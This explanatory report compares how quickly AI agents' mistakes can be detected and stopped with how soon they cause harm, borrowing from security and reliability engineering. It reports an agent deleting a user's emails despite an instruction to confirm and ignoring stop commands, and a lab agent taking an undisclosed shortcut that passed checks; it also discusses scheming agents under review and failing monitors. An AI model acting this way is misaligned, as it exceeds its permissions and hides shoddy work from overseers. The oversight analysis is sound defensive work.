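# Time to detect versus time to harm: choosing how to oversee AI agents

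## What it means to catch an agent's mistake in time

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and waits for the next message, an agent runs in a loop in which a program reads the model's output as instructions, tools execute them, and the results go back to the model, which then produces the next step. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. A commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines both fit this definition. Agents are already common among software developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke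 and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used them and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 that put the share at 59%.

Chatbots and agents both make mistakes, but an agent can act on its own. For example, a language model can describe an investment strategy, while an agent can place the trades (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026). Someone who reads a bad strategy can notice the problem before acting on it, but a bad trade by an agent goes through without that pause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says agents add risk because their failures can cause harm before anyone has had an opportunity to intervene.

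The harm may also leave no trace in the finished work, so someone who checks only that work will miss it. Wu and colleagues point out that a coding agent can delete data with a command, or expose a password by reading a file, and still hand over code that looks good.

A simple test for choosing how to oversee an agent is whether somebody would find a mistake and stop it before it did damage. The answer depends on when the checking happens and how soon a mistake does damage.

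### Checking before, during and after

An oversight regime is a way for people or programs to check an agent's work. In a *pre-execution check*, a person or program must allow an action before it runs. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code by default asks the user for approval before it runs commands or modifies files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Live watching* means observing an agent while it works, with the power to stop it, but without approving each action. *Later review* means examining the agent's output or logs after it has acted.

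In practice, people mix these approaches. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. The developers described both monitoring agents in real time and reviewing their work afterward. They also did a good deal of work before the agent started, setting its limits and going through the plan with it.

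An agent runs *unattended* when nobody is watching it while it works. Automatic checks may still block some of its actions, and somebody may read the logs in the evening.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate from a switch. At a gate, the process produces nothing until a person contributes something, such as approval. With a switch, the process runs by default, and a person outside it can redirect or halt it. The paper then divides switches by timing. In synchronous oversight, a person monitors in real time and can intervene immediately. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews daily logs or a weekly audit and intervenes after a delay. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits before the system operates. The paper's example is a self-driving car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although someone can adjust the trigger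 distance beforehand.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) adopted these three terms in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, for a study of eight university tutors who reviewed students' chats with an AI learning assistant. They expect asynchronous review to become more common because it scales better as systems grow more autonomous.

Live watching is synchronous oversight, and later review is usually asynchronous. Anticipatory oversight consists of limits that still apply when the agent is unattended, such as permissions, spending limits and folders it cannot open. A human check before execution falls outside these three categories because it is a gate. The difference between a gate and live watching matters most when the person looks away, since the work stops at a gate but continues under live watching. A gate must come before the action, however. If an agent asks only after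 it has done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide the field by purpose instead. Control is operational, takes place before or during the system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid future ones. They call the two together supervision. (This report follows looser everyday usage, so "oversight regime" covers both.) They observe that oversight can prevent a failure only with the help of control. An alarm doesn't prevent anything unless someone responds by changing what the system does, so live monitoring needs both a way to notice problems and a way to stop them.

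Later review can still come early enough to prevent harm. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a bank sometimes discovers a fraud after the payment but in time to reverse it. Baum and Laux also allow for this possibility. Their test is whether someone can intervene before an output takes effect, so if a reviewer goes through a batch of decisions before any of them takes effect, they class the arrangement as synchronous "with latency", however long the delay. Telling whether a regime catches a mistake in time therefore requires comparing the time to detect with the time to harm, because the regime's name doesn't settle it.

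### From the mistake to the damage

When things go well, events come in this order. The agent takes a mistaken action, meaning one its user would not have wanted. Some time later, there is a first visible sign that an observer in the right place could see. A person or monitoring program then recognises the action as a mistake. Finally, a person or program stops the mistake by halting or reversing its effects before they cause irreversible damage. In other cases, the damage can come before anyone recognises the mistake, or even before there is anything to see.

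An agent's mistake may be visible long before anyone recognizes it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies under a light. The agent measured one fly and used its speed for the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted error and the agent would have passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Someone watching only the output could not have noticed it, however closely they watched.

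Three lengths of time follow from this line of events:

- *Time to harm* runs from the mistaken action to the first damage that nobody can undo at acceptable cost.
- *Time to detect* runs from the mistaken action until a person or monitor recognises it as a mistake.
- *Time to respond* runs from that recognition until somebody has stopped or reversed the effects.

The first two start at the same moment, the mistaken action, whether or not anyone can see anything yet. For the mistake to be harmless, the following has to hold:

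**time to harm > time to detect + time to respond**

The difference between the two sides is the *margin*:

**margin = time to harm − (time to detect + time to respond)**

A positive margin means that somebody caught the mistake in time. The security writer Winn Schwartau proposed a condition of the same form for defending computer networks. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) applies much the same test to agents, and recommends comparing the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the alert and stop delays under a realistic workload. Using the shortest time is prudent because an average would hide the cases in which damage came quickly. The condition treats each time as a single known number, and leaves out probabilities and costs.

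The first definition needs the phrase "at acceptable cost" because almost any damage can be undone with enough money and effort. A deleted file with a good backup is easy to restore. Time to harm therefore depends as much on where the agent acts as on what it does. The same deletion has a time to harm of a few seconds in a folder without backups, and of weeks if the system keeps old versions for a month.

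### Why noticing is not enough

In late February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, saw the agent OpenClaw start to delete the messages in her inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that she ordered it to stop from her phone, without success, and had to run to her computer. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue seems to have recognised the mistake almost as soon as it began, but because she could not stop the agent remotely, her response time depended on how quickly she could reach the computer.

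Organisations have the same problem, but with more people involved. According to Raftari's reconstruction of the 2026 OpenAI security incident, monitoring picked up warning signs before the agents reached another company's systems, but the evaluation continued.

Stopping an agent can take several steps after the first alert. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. It adds that the steps may overlap, since an automatic limit can halt a process on a warning sign before anyone has worked out what is wrong. This shortens the response but causes some needless stops. The paper also notes that stopping the source may prevent further damage without undoing the earlier effects. For example, false records written by an agent remain after someone switches it off.

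The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the longer the response can take as well. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an agent that writes code and faces shutdown if reviewers catch it scheming. The paper raises the objection that the agent's code might reach a product before the agent is shut down. Its main answer is to hold back every change until it has passed review, so that any damage can only come after the check. For problems found later, it prescribes a quarantine, in which people trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state, remove it from every build and check it again. That might be a short list after an hour, but it could be most of a project after a month.

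### A price list at ten o'clock

In an invented example, an online shop asks an agent to update a few prices. At 10:00 the agent overwrites the whole price list with wrong ones. The shop starts charging customers from the new list at 12:00, and correcting the list takes 15 minutes. The shop counts the first wrong charge as damage it cannot undo at acceptable cost, because it would have to write to customers, refund some of them and honour orders it had priced too low. Time to harm is therefore two hours, and time to respond is 15 minutes.

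An employee watching the agent notices the mistake at 10:05 and restores the right prices by 10:20. A colleague who reviews the day's changes at 17:00 finds the same mistake and finishes correcting it at 17:15, after more than five hours of wrong charges. The table also includes a review at 11:30.

| Oversight regime | Time to detect | Time to respond | Correct prices back at | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
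| Live watching, mistake noticed at 10:05 | 5 min | 15 min | 10:20 | +1 h 40 min |
| Later review at 11:30 | 1 h 30 min | 15 min | 11:45 | +15 min |
| Later review at 17:00 | 7 h | 15 min | 17:15 | −5 h 15 min |

Subtracting the time to respond from the time to harm gives a deadline of 11:45 for recognising the mistake. Any oversight regime that reliably meets it protects the noon customers. The watcher's extra 85 minutes over the 11:30 review help only if the correction takes longer than expected. Switching off the agent at 10:05 would not have helped if nobody had then put the old prices back on the list.

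The afternoon review comes too late to keep the first customer from paying the wrong price, but it does stop the wrong charges from continuing. Manheim and Homewood note that finding a failure afterwards also helps people avoid repeating it.

The shop could also keep the reviewer's hours the same and delay new prices until 09:00 the next morning. Time to harm would then be 23 hours, and the 17:00 review would have a margin of 15 hours and 45 minutes.

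### What the watching costs

Live watching easily passes the test in this example, but it takes up an employee's morning. People hand work to agents so they can do something else. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine the core value of agents, their ability to operate autonomously, and Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

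People also struggle to stay attentive all day. Anthropic reports that frequent approval requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, most of whom said that agents had lightened their workload, though many found supervising them mentally demanding. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These findings are self-reported, and the researchers did not design the sample to be representative, but they fit Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, in which developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

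When Wu and colleagues asked the same developers what would make them grant an agent more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. An observable agent widens the margin by shortening the time to detect, and a reversible one widens it by delaying the point at which damage becomes permanent.

Live watching uses up the attention people hoped to save by delegating, so they have to decide when it is worth having. For the price list, that depends on whether the shop can count on somebody looking before 11:45.

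## How security compares detection time with attack time

Security engineers worked with deadlines like the shop's 11:45 long before there were AI agents. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, describes a method, simple enough for a hand-held calculator, for estimating the probability that guards will arrive in time to interrupt an intruder. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a later Sandia presentation, gives the rule behind it, which is that the response must take less time than the intruder still needs when the first alarm goes off. The last point on the intruder's route where this holds is the "critical detection point". If the first alarm comes later, the guards will arrive too late to prevent the theft. A US military design standard for alarm systems, *UFC 4-021-02NF*, contains much the same rule.

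In the 1990s Winn Schwartau applied this reasoning to computer networks and called it time-based security. In *Time-Based Security Fundamentals*, he traces the idea to an evening in a Warsaw bar in 1996.

### Protection, detection and reaction

Schwartau's condition for a secure system is

**P > D + R**

where P is the time for which a barrier holds an attacker off, and D (detection) and R (reaction) correspond to time to detect and time to respond. P is narrower than time to harm, because it ends when the barrier gives way, and the damage may come later.

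Schwartau illustrates the condition with a robbery at a jewellery shop. A hammer breaks the window at once, so P is zero. The sensors register the broken glass within a second, so D is 1 second. The alarm then takes 20 seconds to call the police, who need 20 seconds to judge whether the call is real and another 20 to alert a patrol car. The car arrives one to four minutes later. The robbers plan for the fastest arrival, which gives them 120 seconds.

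With P at zero the condition cannot hold, so Schwartau calculates the *exposure*, E, instead:

**E = D + R = 1 + 120 = 121 seconds**

The owner can then estimate how much a gang could carry off in two minutes, and an insurer can price that loss. However, two minutes is a cautious estimate from the robbers' point of view. A cautious owner would plan for the slowest car, which makes the reaction time 300 seconds and the exposure time 301 seconds.

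Schwartau's network example works the same way. An intrusion detection system recognises an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying somebody takes two minutes, that person needs five minutes to reach a place where they can act, and the repair takes another two minutes. The exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and all but 10 seconds is reaction time. Even this is optimistic, since Schwartau says that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, from 17:00 on a Friday to 09:00 on the following Monday.

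### Why the model does not trust the barrier

Manufacturers of safes can measure protection as the time a torch of a given temperature takes to burn through the wall. Schwartau argues that nobody can do this for a network. Networks change constantly, attackers find new flaws every day, and administrators misconfigure security products or switch them off for maintenance and forget to switch them back on. A test of the defences is therefore reliable only for the moment it is run. He sets the protection time, P, to zero unless somebody can show otherwise. In an article for Times Higher Education he calls protection "unmeasurable" and recommends relying on it less by speeding up detection and reaction, which an organisation can time.

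This is more convincing for reaction than for detection. A company can hold a drill on a Saturday night and time how long someone takes to disconnect a server. It can also time how quickly its software recognises an attack it already knows. Schwartau's 10 seconds applies only to known attacks, and a company can't time the detection of an attack that nobody has thought of. A review of his book *Time Based Security* on the website Attrition said that the book diagnosed the problem well but gave no practical method for applying its formulas to a working network.

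Exposure also allows for damage that grows over time, as when a robber takes more jewellery with every minute, whereas the condition P > D + R has a single deadline. *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (Klaška, Musil and colleagues, 2022) models a guard who moves between vulnerable targets, with damage that depends on the time between the start of an attack and its discovery. Under that assumption, detecting an attack sooner limits the damage even if some has already been done, as with the shop's 17:00 review of its prices.

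### The hijacked airliner and the 2017 model

*When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) turns Schwartau's three time measures into a mathematical game. The paper opens with the hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome on 17 February 2014. The co-pilot took over the aircraft and flew it to Geneva, where it landed at 6:02, almost two hours before the Swiss Air Force started work at 8:00.

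They count the time the co-pilot needed to take the plane and reach Geneva as protection time. Detection was quick because he announced the hijacking himself, but the reaction was far too slow. Switzerland monitored its airspace around the clock, as The Washington Times (2014) reported, but had no fighters ready to send.

According to AIN's *Swiss Fighters Stay On Ground During Hijack* (2014), Italian and then French fighters did escort the airliner, but under agreements with Switzerland they could not fire their weapons in Swiss airspace. The co-pilot wanted asylum, and nobody was hurt. A defender who reacts too late cannot prevent damage, but the damage may still not happen.

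Switzerland later paid for a faster reaction. Swissinfo (2020) reported that from the end of 2020 two armed jets would be ready to take off within 15 minutes at any hour, which required about 100 extra posts and 30 million francs a year.

In the game, an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a server. The attacker starts an attack every *t*<sub>A</sub> hours, and each attack takes *p* hours to succeed. The defender checks the server every *t*<sub>D</sub> hours. A check that starts after an attack has succeeded takes *d* hours to find it, and the defender then needs *r* hours to restore a safe state. Each player tries to maximize the share of time it controls the server, minus the cost of its moves.

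The model assumes that both players move on a regular schedule, that neither knows exactly when the other will move, and that *p*, *d* and *r* are constant. It also assumes that a check never finds an attack still in progress, which is pessimistic for the defender, and always finds one that has succeeded, which is optimistic.

The results depend on how often the defender checks. If checks are frequent compared with attacks, each successful attack gives the attacker control for an average of

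***t*<sub>D</sub>/2 + *d* + *r***

The attack succeeds at a random moment between two checks, so the next check comes half an interval later on average. Protection time doesn't affect how long the takeover lasts, because a stronger barrier delays only its start.

If checks are rare, the defender controls the server in each interval between checks for an average of only

***t*<sub>A</sub>/2 + *p***

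On average, the next attack starts *t*<sub>A</sub>/2 hours after the defender restores the server, and it succeeds *p* hours later. The attacker then keeps control until the next check. Detecting and reacting faster would only make the defender's short period of control start and end earlier.

In this example with invented numbers, an attack starts every 100 hours and takes 4 hours to succeed, 2 hours to find once a check begins, and 1 hour to repair. The table shows the share of time that the defender controls the server.

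| Change | Checks every 20 hours | Checks every 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 27% |
| Protection time doubled to 8 hours | 87% | 29% |
| Detection and reaction times cut to zero | 90% | 27% |

Farhang and Grossklags conclude that a defender who checks often should invest in faster detection and reaction, and a defender who checks rarely should invest only in protection. In this example, checking more often helps far more than either investment.

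Checks also cost money. When attacks are rare enough, the best interval between checks is √(2*c*<sub>k</sub>*t*<sub>A</sub>), where *c*<sub>k</sub> is the cost of a check. A check that costs four times as much should therefore be run half as often.

A defender may also be unsure whether an alarm is real. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) models a defender who has a limited number of defensive actions and must decide when to use them. Acting on a doubtful alarm leaves fewer actions for later.

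### Dwell time

*Dwell time* is how long an intruder is present before somebody detects it. Google's security firm Mandiant publishes a yearly figure from the intrusions it investigates. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

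Other attacks move much faster. Often one criminal group breaks in and hands the access to another, which uses it, for example, to install ransomware that locks the victim's files until the victim pays. The median time from the first access to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds by 2025. The hand-off isn't yet damage, but a defender with Schwartau's 9 minutes and 10 seconds would usually still be reacting to the first group when the second arrived.

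A median of 14 days describes neither kind of attack well, and it can change even if defenders detect each kind as quickly as before. Suppose defenders find every criminal intrusion after 5 days and every espionage intrusion after 120. If five of nine intrusions are criminal, the median is 5 days, but if only four are, it is 120. A less extreme shift of this kind probably happened in 2025. Among the groups Mandiant observed, the financially motivated share fell from 55% to 41%, while the espionage share doubled to 16%. Mandiant attributes the rise in the median largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Its announcement of the figures, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), also cites attackers' growing skill at evading detection.

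A short dwell time isn't always good news, either. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Dwell time in these cases ends when the attacker demands payment, usually after doing the damage.

Dwell time figures leave out intrusions that nobody ever finds, because a dwell time needs a date of discovery. Including them would probably raise the median, but nobody knows by how much. The start date can be missing too. Mandiant reports an average dwell time of 393 days for intrusions with a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days and so have no record of how the intruder got in. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) examined 2,123 breach notices filed in California between 2012 and 2020. In 37% of them, at least one of the two dates needed to calculate the time to discovery was missing.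 In 18%, the organisation found the breach on the day it happened.

Farhang and Grossklags had similar trouble with a public database of security incidents. Only 150 of 1,795 cases of hacking or malicious software had an exact time to discovery, and those times averaged 198 days. They had to leave out entries recorded only as "Seconds" or "Months", and the shortest remaining time was 10 hours, so the average excludes the quickest discoveries.

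To tell whether a defender was in time, the dwell time has to be compared with the time to harm, and there is very little data on both. In the same database only four cases gave exact times both for the discovery and for the moment the data left the victim's network. The data left first in all four:

| Data left after | Discovery after |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 15 days |
| 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 weeks | 1 month |
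| 2 months | 1 year |

These four cases show that finding a breach after 10 days can be too late, just as finding it after a year can, but they are too few to establish a rate.

### From intruders to agents

An agent that makes an honest mistake does not try to hide it. It does not wait until nobody is looking, wipe the logs, or hunt for the backups, which Mandiant says ransomware groups now do. (An agent that conceals its actions is closer to an intruder.) So the part of the 2017 model in which the attacker adapts its schedule to the defender's does not apply, but the arithmetic of checking still does, with *t*<sub>A</sub> as the time between mistakes. The 122 days for spies is a poor estimate of how long an agent's mistake will go undetected, because spies work hard to stay hidden.

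Honest mistakes can still be hard to notice. According to Mandiant, some of the intruders who go undetected longest use valid accounts and the system's own tools, so their activity looks like ordinary administration. By default, an agent also works with an account and tools that its owner gave it, so an alarm designed to catch intruders is unlikely to go off when the agent overwrites the wrong file.

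The security literature contains little on how long such mistakes last. Schwartau leaves insiders out of the network example, although the slides for *Analogue Network Security* (2015) list insiders' errors among the reasons not to rely on protection. Farhang and Grossklags excluded incidents that resulted only from error, because they were studying malicious attacks.

Protection time changes the most when the threat is an agent rather than an intruder. An intruder has to get past some barrier, even a weak one. An agent starts inside with permission to act, so its protection time is close to zero unless someone adds a delay or a way to undo its actions. The shop with the wrong price list had two hours of protection only because it did not use the new list until noon. If it had used the list immediately, customers would have paid wrong prices for 20 minutes, even with an employee watching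 the agent.

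## How reliability engineering sets inspection intervals for hidden failures

Like a worn part, an agent's honest mistake may do no harm for weeks, until something happens that depends on it. Airlines have dealt with failures like this for decades and have a method for deciding how often to check for them.

Reliability-centred maintenance ranks failures by their consequences rather than their frequency. Nowlan and Heap, two United Airlines managers, described the method in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a book written for the US Department of Defense. An airline using it schedules an inspection or a replacement only if doing so prevents a consequence worth preventing. This removed much routine work. According to the Department of the Army's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM)* manual (2003), airlines overhauled 339 items on a schedule for the older DC-8 airliner but only seven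 for the DC-10.

### Evident and hidden failures

A failure is *evident* if the crew will notice it during their normal duties, and *hidden* otherwise. *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, a paper by Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues from Airbus and a university in Toulouse, gives the example of an aircraft with an active radio and a standby radio. The pilots notice if the active radio fails, but not if the standby fails, because the active one still works. A smoke alarm's failure is also hidden, because nobody notices it until there is smoke.

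Nowlan and Heap describe two kinds of hidden function. One kind, such as an engine's fire detector, works all the time but gives no sign if it stops. The other, such as a fire extinguisher, is used only when needed, so the crew doesn't find out whether it works until then. A program that monitors an agent and raises an alarm is like the fire detector, since on a normal day it is silent whether or not it is working. A backup of the agent's files is more like the extinguisher.

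Engineers can often make a hidden failure evident by adding an instrument. For example, a monitor could send a short message every minute, and an alarm could go off when the messages stop. This would reveal a crashed monitor, but not one that keeps running after it stops detecting mistakes.

Lienhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that hidden failures make up as much as 40% of the ways a modern industrial system can fail, and that up to 80% of these hidden failures need regular tests.

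### When the protection is already dead

A hidden failure does harm only when a *demand* occurs, such as a fire when the alarm has failed, or a mistake by an agent when its monitor has stopped working. Nowlan and Heap call the combination of a hidden failure and a demand a *multiple failure*.

An example with two aircraft parts shows the danger of hidden failures. Each part has a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a flight. If both work at take-off, the chance that both fail on the same flight is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If one has already failed without anyone on board knowing, the chance of ending up with neither is 1 in 100, which is a hundred times higher.

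Adding a spare doesn't remove the problem of hidden failures. *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (Efficient Plant, 2003), by Neil Bloom, who managed maintenance programmes at the San Onofre nuclear power station, describes a plant with two pumps. When either pump can do the job and neither has a failure indicator, the plant keeps running after the first one fails. An engineer who considers one failure at a time will conclude that neither pump matters much, although the next failure would stop the plant. Similarly, a company whose two monitors on an agent send alerts only when something is wrong may believe both are working long after one has stopped.

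### How often to test a monitor

A *failure-finding task* is a scheduled test of whether a protective device still works. The interval between tests depends on how often the device fails and what fraction of the time its owner can accept it not working.

Suppose a monitor silently breaks once every *M* days on average. Somebody tests it every *T* days and repairs it immediately if it is dead. If *T* is much shorter than *M*, the chance that the monitor breaks between two tests is about *T*/*M*. As in Farhang and Grossklags' model, half the interval is left on average before the next test. Out of every *T* days, the monitor is therefore dead for an average of *T*/*M* × *T*/2 days. Dividing by *T* gives the share of time:

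**dead fraction ≈ *T*/(2*M*)**

Solving for *T* gives the failure-finding interval:

***T* ≈ 2 × *M* × tolerated dead fraction**

If the monitor breaks once in 400 days and is allowed to be broken 1% of the time, the inspection interval is 2 × 400 × 0.01 = 8 days.

EPRI's *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), a guide for US nuclear power plants, applies the same formula to a standby motor that fails 0.05 times a year. With a test every three months, the motor would fail to start about 0.6% of the times the plant needed it. EPRI also points out that extra tests don't make a device fail less often. The monitor breaks once in 400 days whether somebody tests it weekly or yearly, but with weekly tests it stays broken for a much shorter time.

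The fraction of time a monitor can be allowed to be dead should depend on how often the agent makes mistakes that only the monitor would catch. If that happens every 10 days, a monitor that is dead 1% of the time lets one mistake through every 1,000 days on average. To limit this to one every 5,000 days, a company would have to keep the dead fraction to 0.2% by testing the monitor every 1.6 days. Maintenance software described in Bentley's *Calculating a Failure-Finding Interval for an RCM2 Analysis* uses the same inputs: the average time between failures of the protective device, the average time between failures of the thing it protects, and the shortest acceptable average time between times when both have failed.

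The formula assumes a constant failure rate, a perfect test and a *T* much shorter than *M*. With a longer *T*, it overestimates the share of time a device is dead. Nowlan and Heap consider a device that fails every 2,000 hours on average and is tested every 500 hours. They estimate that it is dead 11% of the time, while the formula gives 12.5%. If *T* equals *M*, the formula gives 50% and the true figure is 37%.

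Imperfect tests are a more serious problem. Bentley's software accounts for tests that leave the device disabled, as when someone mutes a monitor's alerts for the test and forgets to turn them back on. If that happened in one test out of a hundred and the alerts stayed off until the next test, these mistakes alone would use up the whole 1% allowance, however short the interval.

A device may also be out of action while it is being tested. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the interval that minimises total dead time as √(2*M* × downtime per test), where the downtime includes an allowance for repairs. If each test takes the monitor offline for 15 minutes, the best interval is about 2.9 days, and testing more often would leave the agent without a working monitor for longer in total. The notes also include a term for faults present from the start, which for a monitor could be a kind of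 mistake it was never able to recognise. Running the same test more often would not help with such a fault.

### Testing the alarm as well as the protection

A good test covers everything from the demand to the response. Lienhardt and colleagues recommend blowing smoke at a smoke detector and checking whether the alarm sounds. For a switch that should stop a machine when the oil pressure drops, they suggest lowering the pressure to see whether the machine stops. To test the oversight of an agent, somebody could have it try to delete a worthless file that it has no permission to touch, then check that the alert reaches the person on duty and that the agent stops. Checking only that the monitoring program is running doesn't test either of those steps.

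Alarms can fail silently too. MathPages' *Latencies and Periodic Repairs* describes an aircraft with a protective system that tests itself before every two-hour flight. If the test fails, two alert lights come on, and mechanics must repair the system before take-off. But both lights can burn out without anyone noticing, and then the protection can also fail unnoticed. The table shows how different extra checks affect the average probability, per flight hour, that the protection and both lights have all failed.

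| Extra check | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Protection, every 150 hours | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Protection, before every flight | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Alert lights, every 1,000 hours | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Protection every 150 hours and lights every 1,000 hours | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With the failure rates in this example, checking the lights every 1,000 hours works slightly better than checking the protection before every flight. As long as one light works, the crew learns of a failed system before the next take-off, so infrequent checks of the lights are enough to maintain very frequent checks of the protection.

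If mechanics find at a 150-hour check that the protection has failed, and repair it but not the lights, the probability is about seven times as high as in the table. Someone who finds that a monitor has stopped working should therefore also find out why no alert reached anyone.

### Defects that wait for a rare input

An agent can also leave a hidden failure in its own work. Suppose an agent rewrites a shop's checkout code and introduces a bug that overcharges customers with foreign addresses. The shop gets an order from one of these customers once every 30 days on average, and a programmer reviews the agent's changes every week. The bug is the hidden failure, and each of these orders is a demand.

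The chance of harm depends on how much time is left before the next review. If *s* days are left and demands arrive at random at a rate of *d* per day, the chance that none arrives is e^(−*ds*), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*ds*). The bug may have appeared at any moment since the last review, so *s* is equally likely to have any value between 0 and the review interval *T*. Averaging over these values gives:

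**chance of harm before the next review = 1 − (1 − e^(−*dT*))/(*dT*)**

With *d* = 1/30 and *T* = 7, this is about 11%. For short intervals it is close to *dT*/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the risk.

| Review interval | Chance that the bug does harm first |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.6% |
| 7 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 37% |
| 90 days | 68% |

These figures are per bug. If the agent leaves one such bug a month, then even with weekly review, a bug will cause harm about once every nine months.

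The calculation assumes that the programmer fixes the bug at the moment of the review. If the fix takes another two days to reach customers, the risk rises from 11% to 17%. As in the price list example, the calculation compares time to harm with time to detect and time to respond. Here, though, nobody knows in advance when the first foreign order will come, so the result is a probability instead of a margin in hours.

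The formula also applies to the monitor that is tested every 8 days. Say the agent makes a mistake that only the monitor would catch once every 10 days on average. If the monitor breaks, there is a 31% chance that at least one of these mistakes gets through before the next test.

Maintenance researchers use the same mathematics for machines. In *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*, Christer and Waller (1984) modelled factory defects that an inspector can find for some time before they cause a breakdown. According to *Increasing the Probability of Fault Detection*, they assumed that a defect is equally likely to arise at any time since the last inspection and that the delay before the breakdown follows an exponential distribution. The wait for a randomly arriving order follows the same distribution. Unlike a machine defect, which gets worse until it causes a breakdown,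 the checkout bug stays the same and causes harm when a customer's order triggers it.

### Warning signs and the P-F interval

Other failures show signs before they happen. Nowlan and Heap call a detectable sign that a part is about to fail a *potential failure*, and the point at which it no longer does its job a *functional failure*. The time between them is the *P-F interval*. On some engines, for example, turbine blades work loose well before they break off. The engine still runs normally, so pilots don't notice, but a mechanic can find the loose blades by turning the turbine slowly and feeling them with a probe.

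An inspection helps only if it falls within the P-F interval and leaves enough time to act. In the worst case, the sign appears just after an inspection and goes unseen until the next one, *T* later. The inspections must therefore satisfy:

***T* < P-F interval − time to respond**

Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop and starts filling a disk with log files. The problem becomes visible when the disk is 80% full, and 10 hours later the disk is full and the shop's database stops. If clearing the disk takes an hour, somebody has to check it more often than every 9 hours. This limit doesn't depend on how often agents get stuck, because a loop that happens once a year fills the disk as quickly as one that happens every week. The shop may still decide that a yearly problem isn't worth checking for.

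Maintenance World's rule of thumb is to inspect at half the P-F interval, here every 5 hours, but it describes the P-F interval as an average. A loop that writes three times as fast would fill the disk in 3 hours and 20 minutes, so it could start and finish between two inspections. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* similarly criticizes the P-F method for treating the interval as constant when the delay before a real failure varies. An example in Reliabilityweb's *RCM On Condition Task Interval Determination* allows for missed signs and sets a maximum acceptable risk, and it requires inspections at one fifth of the P-F interval.

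The length of the warning also depends on who is looking. Wang describes a car whose exhaust falls off because a bracket has rusted through. The driver gets almost no warning, but a mechanic looking under the car could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. Similarly, the shop's staff would notice the full disk only when the database stopped, unless one of them checked the free space.

Inspectors can also shorten the interval once they see a sign of a developing failure. Nowlan and Heap reproduce instructions for one type of engine, which say to inspect certain vanes again after 600 hours if the burn damage is small, and after 200, 75 or 30 hours as it gets worse. Similarly, a reviewer who finds an agent's log files growing unusually fast could check again in an hour instead of waiting for the next scheduled review.

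Some mistakes give no warning. When an agent deletes a file, the first visible sign is the missing file, so no inspection interval is short enough to catch the deletion beforehand. If a failure threatens safety and no maintenance task reduces the risk enough, Nowlan and Heap require the manufacturer to redesign the part. For the agent, a redesign could mean removing its permission to delete files or keeping copies of them.

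### Where agents differ from aircraft parts

It is reasonable to assume a constant failure rate for complex machines because they fail for many unrelated reasons. Of 50 new jet engines that Nowlan and Heap tracked, 21 failed within 2,000 hours, at widely scattered ages. An agent's mistakes are more likely to share a cause. If it misunderstands an instruction, it may repeat the error in every file it edits. Suppose it puts the checkout bug in ten places, and each copy has its own trigger that occurs once every 30 days on average. The chance that at least one copy does harm before a weekly review is 61%, compared with 11% for a single copy.

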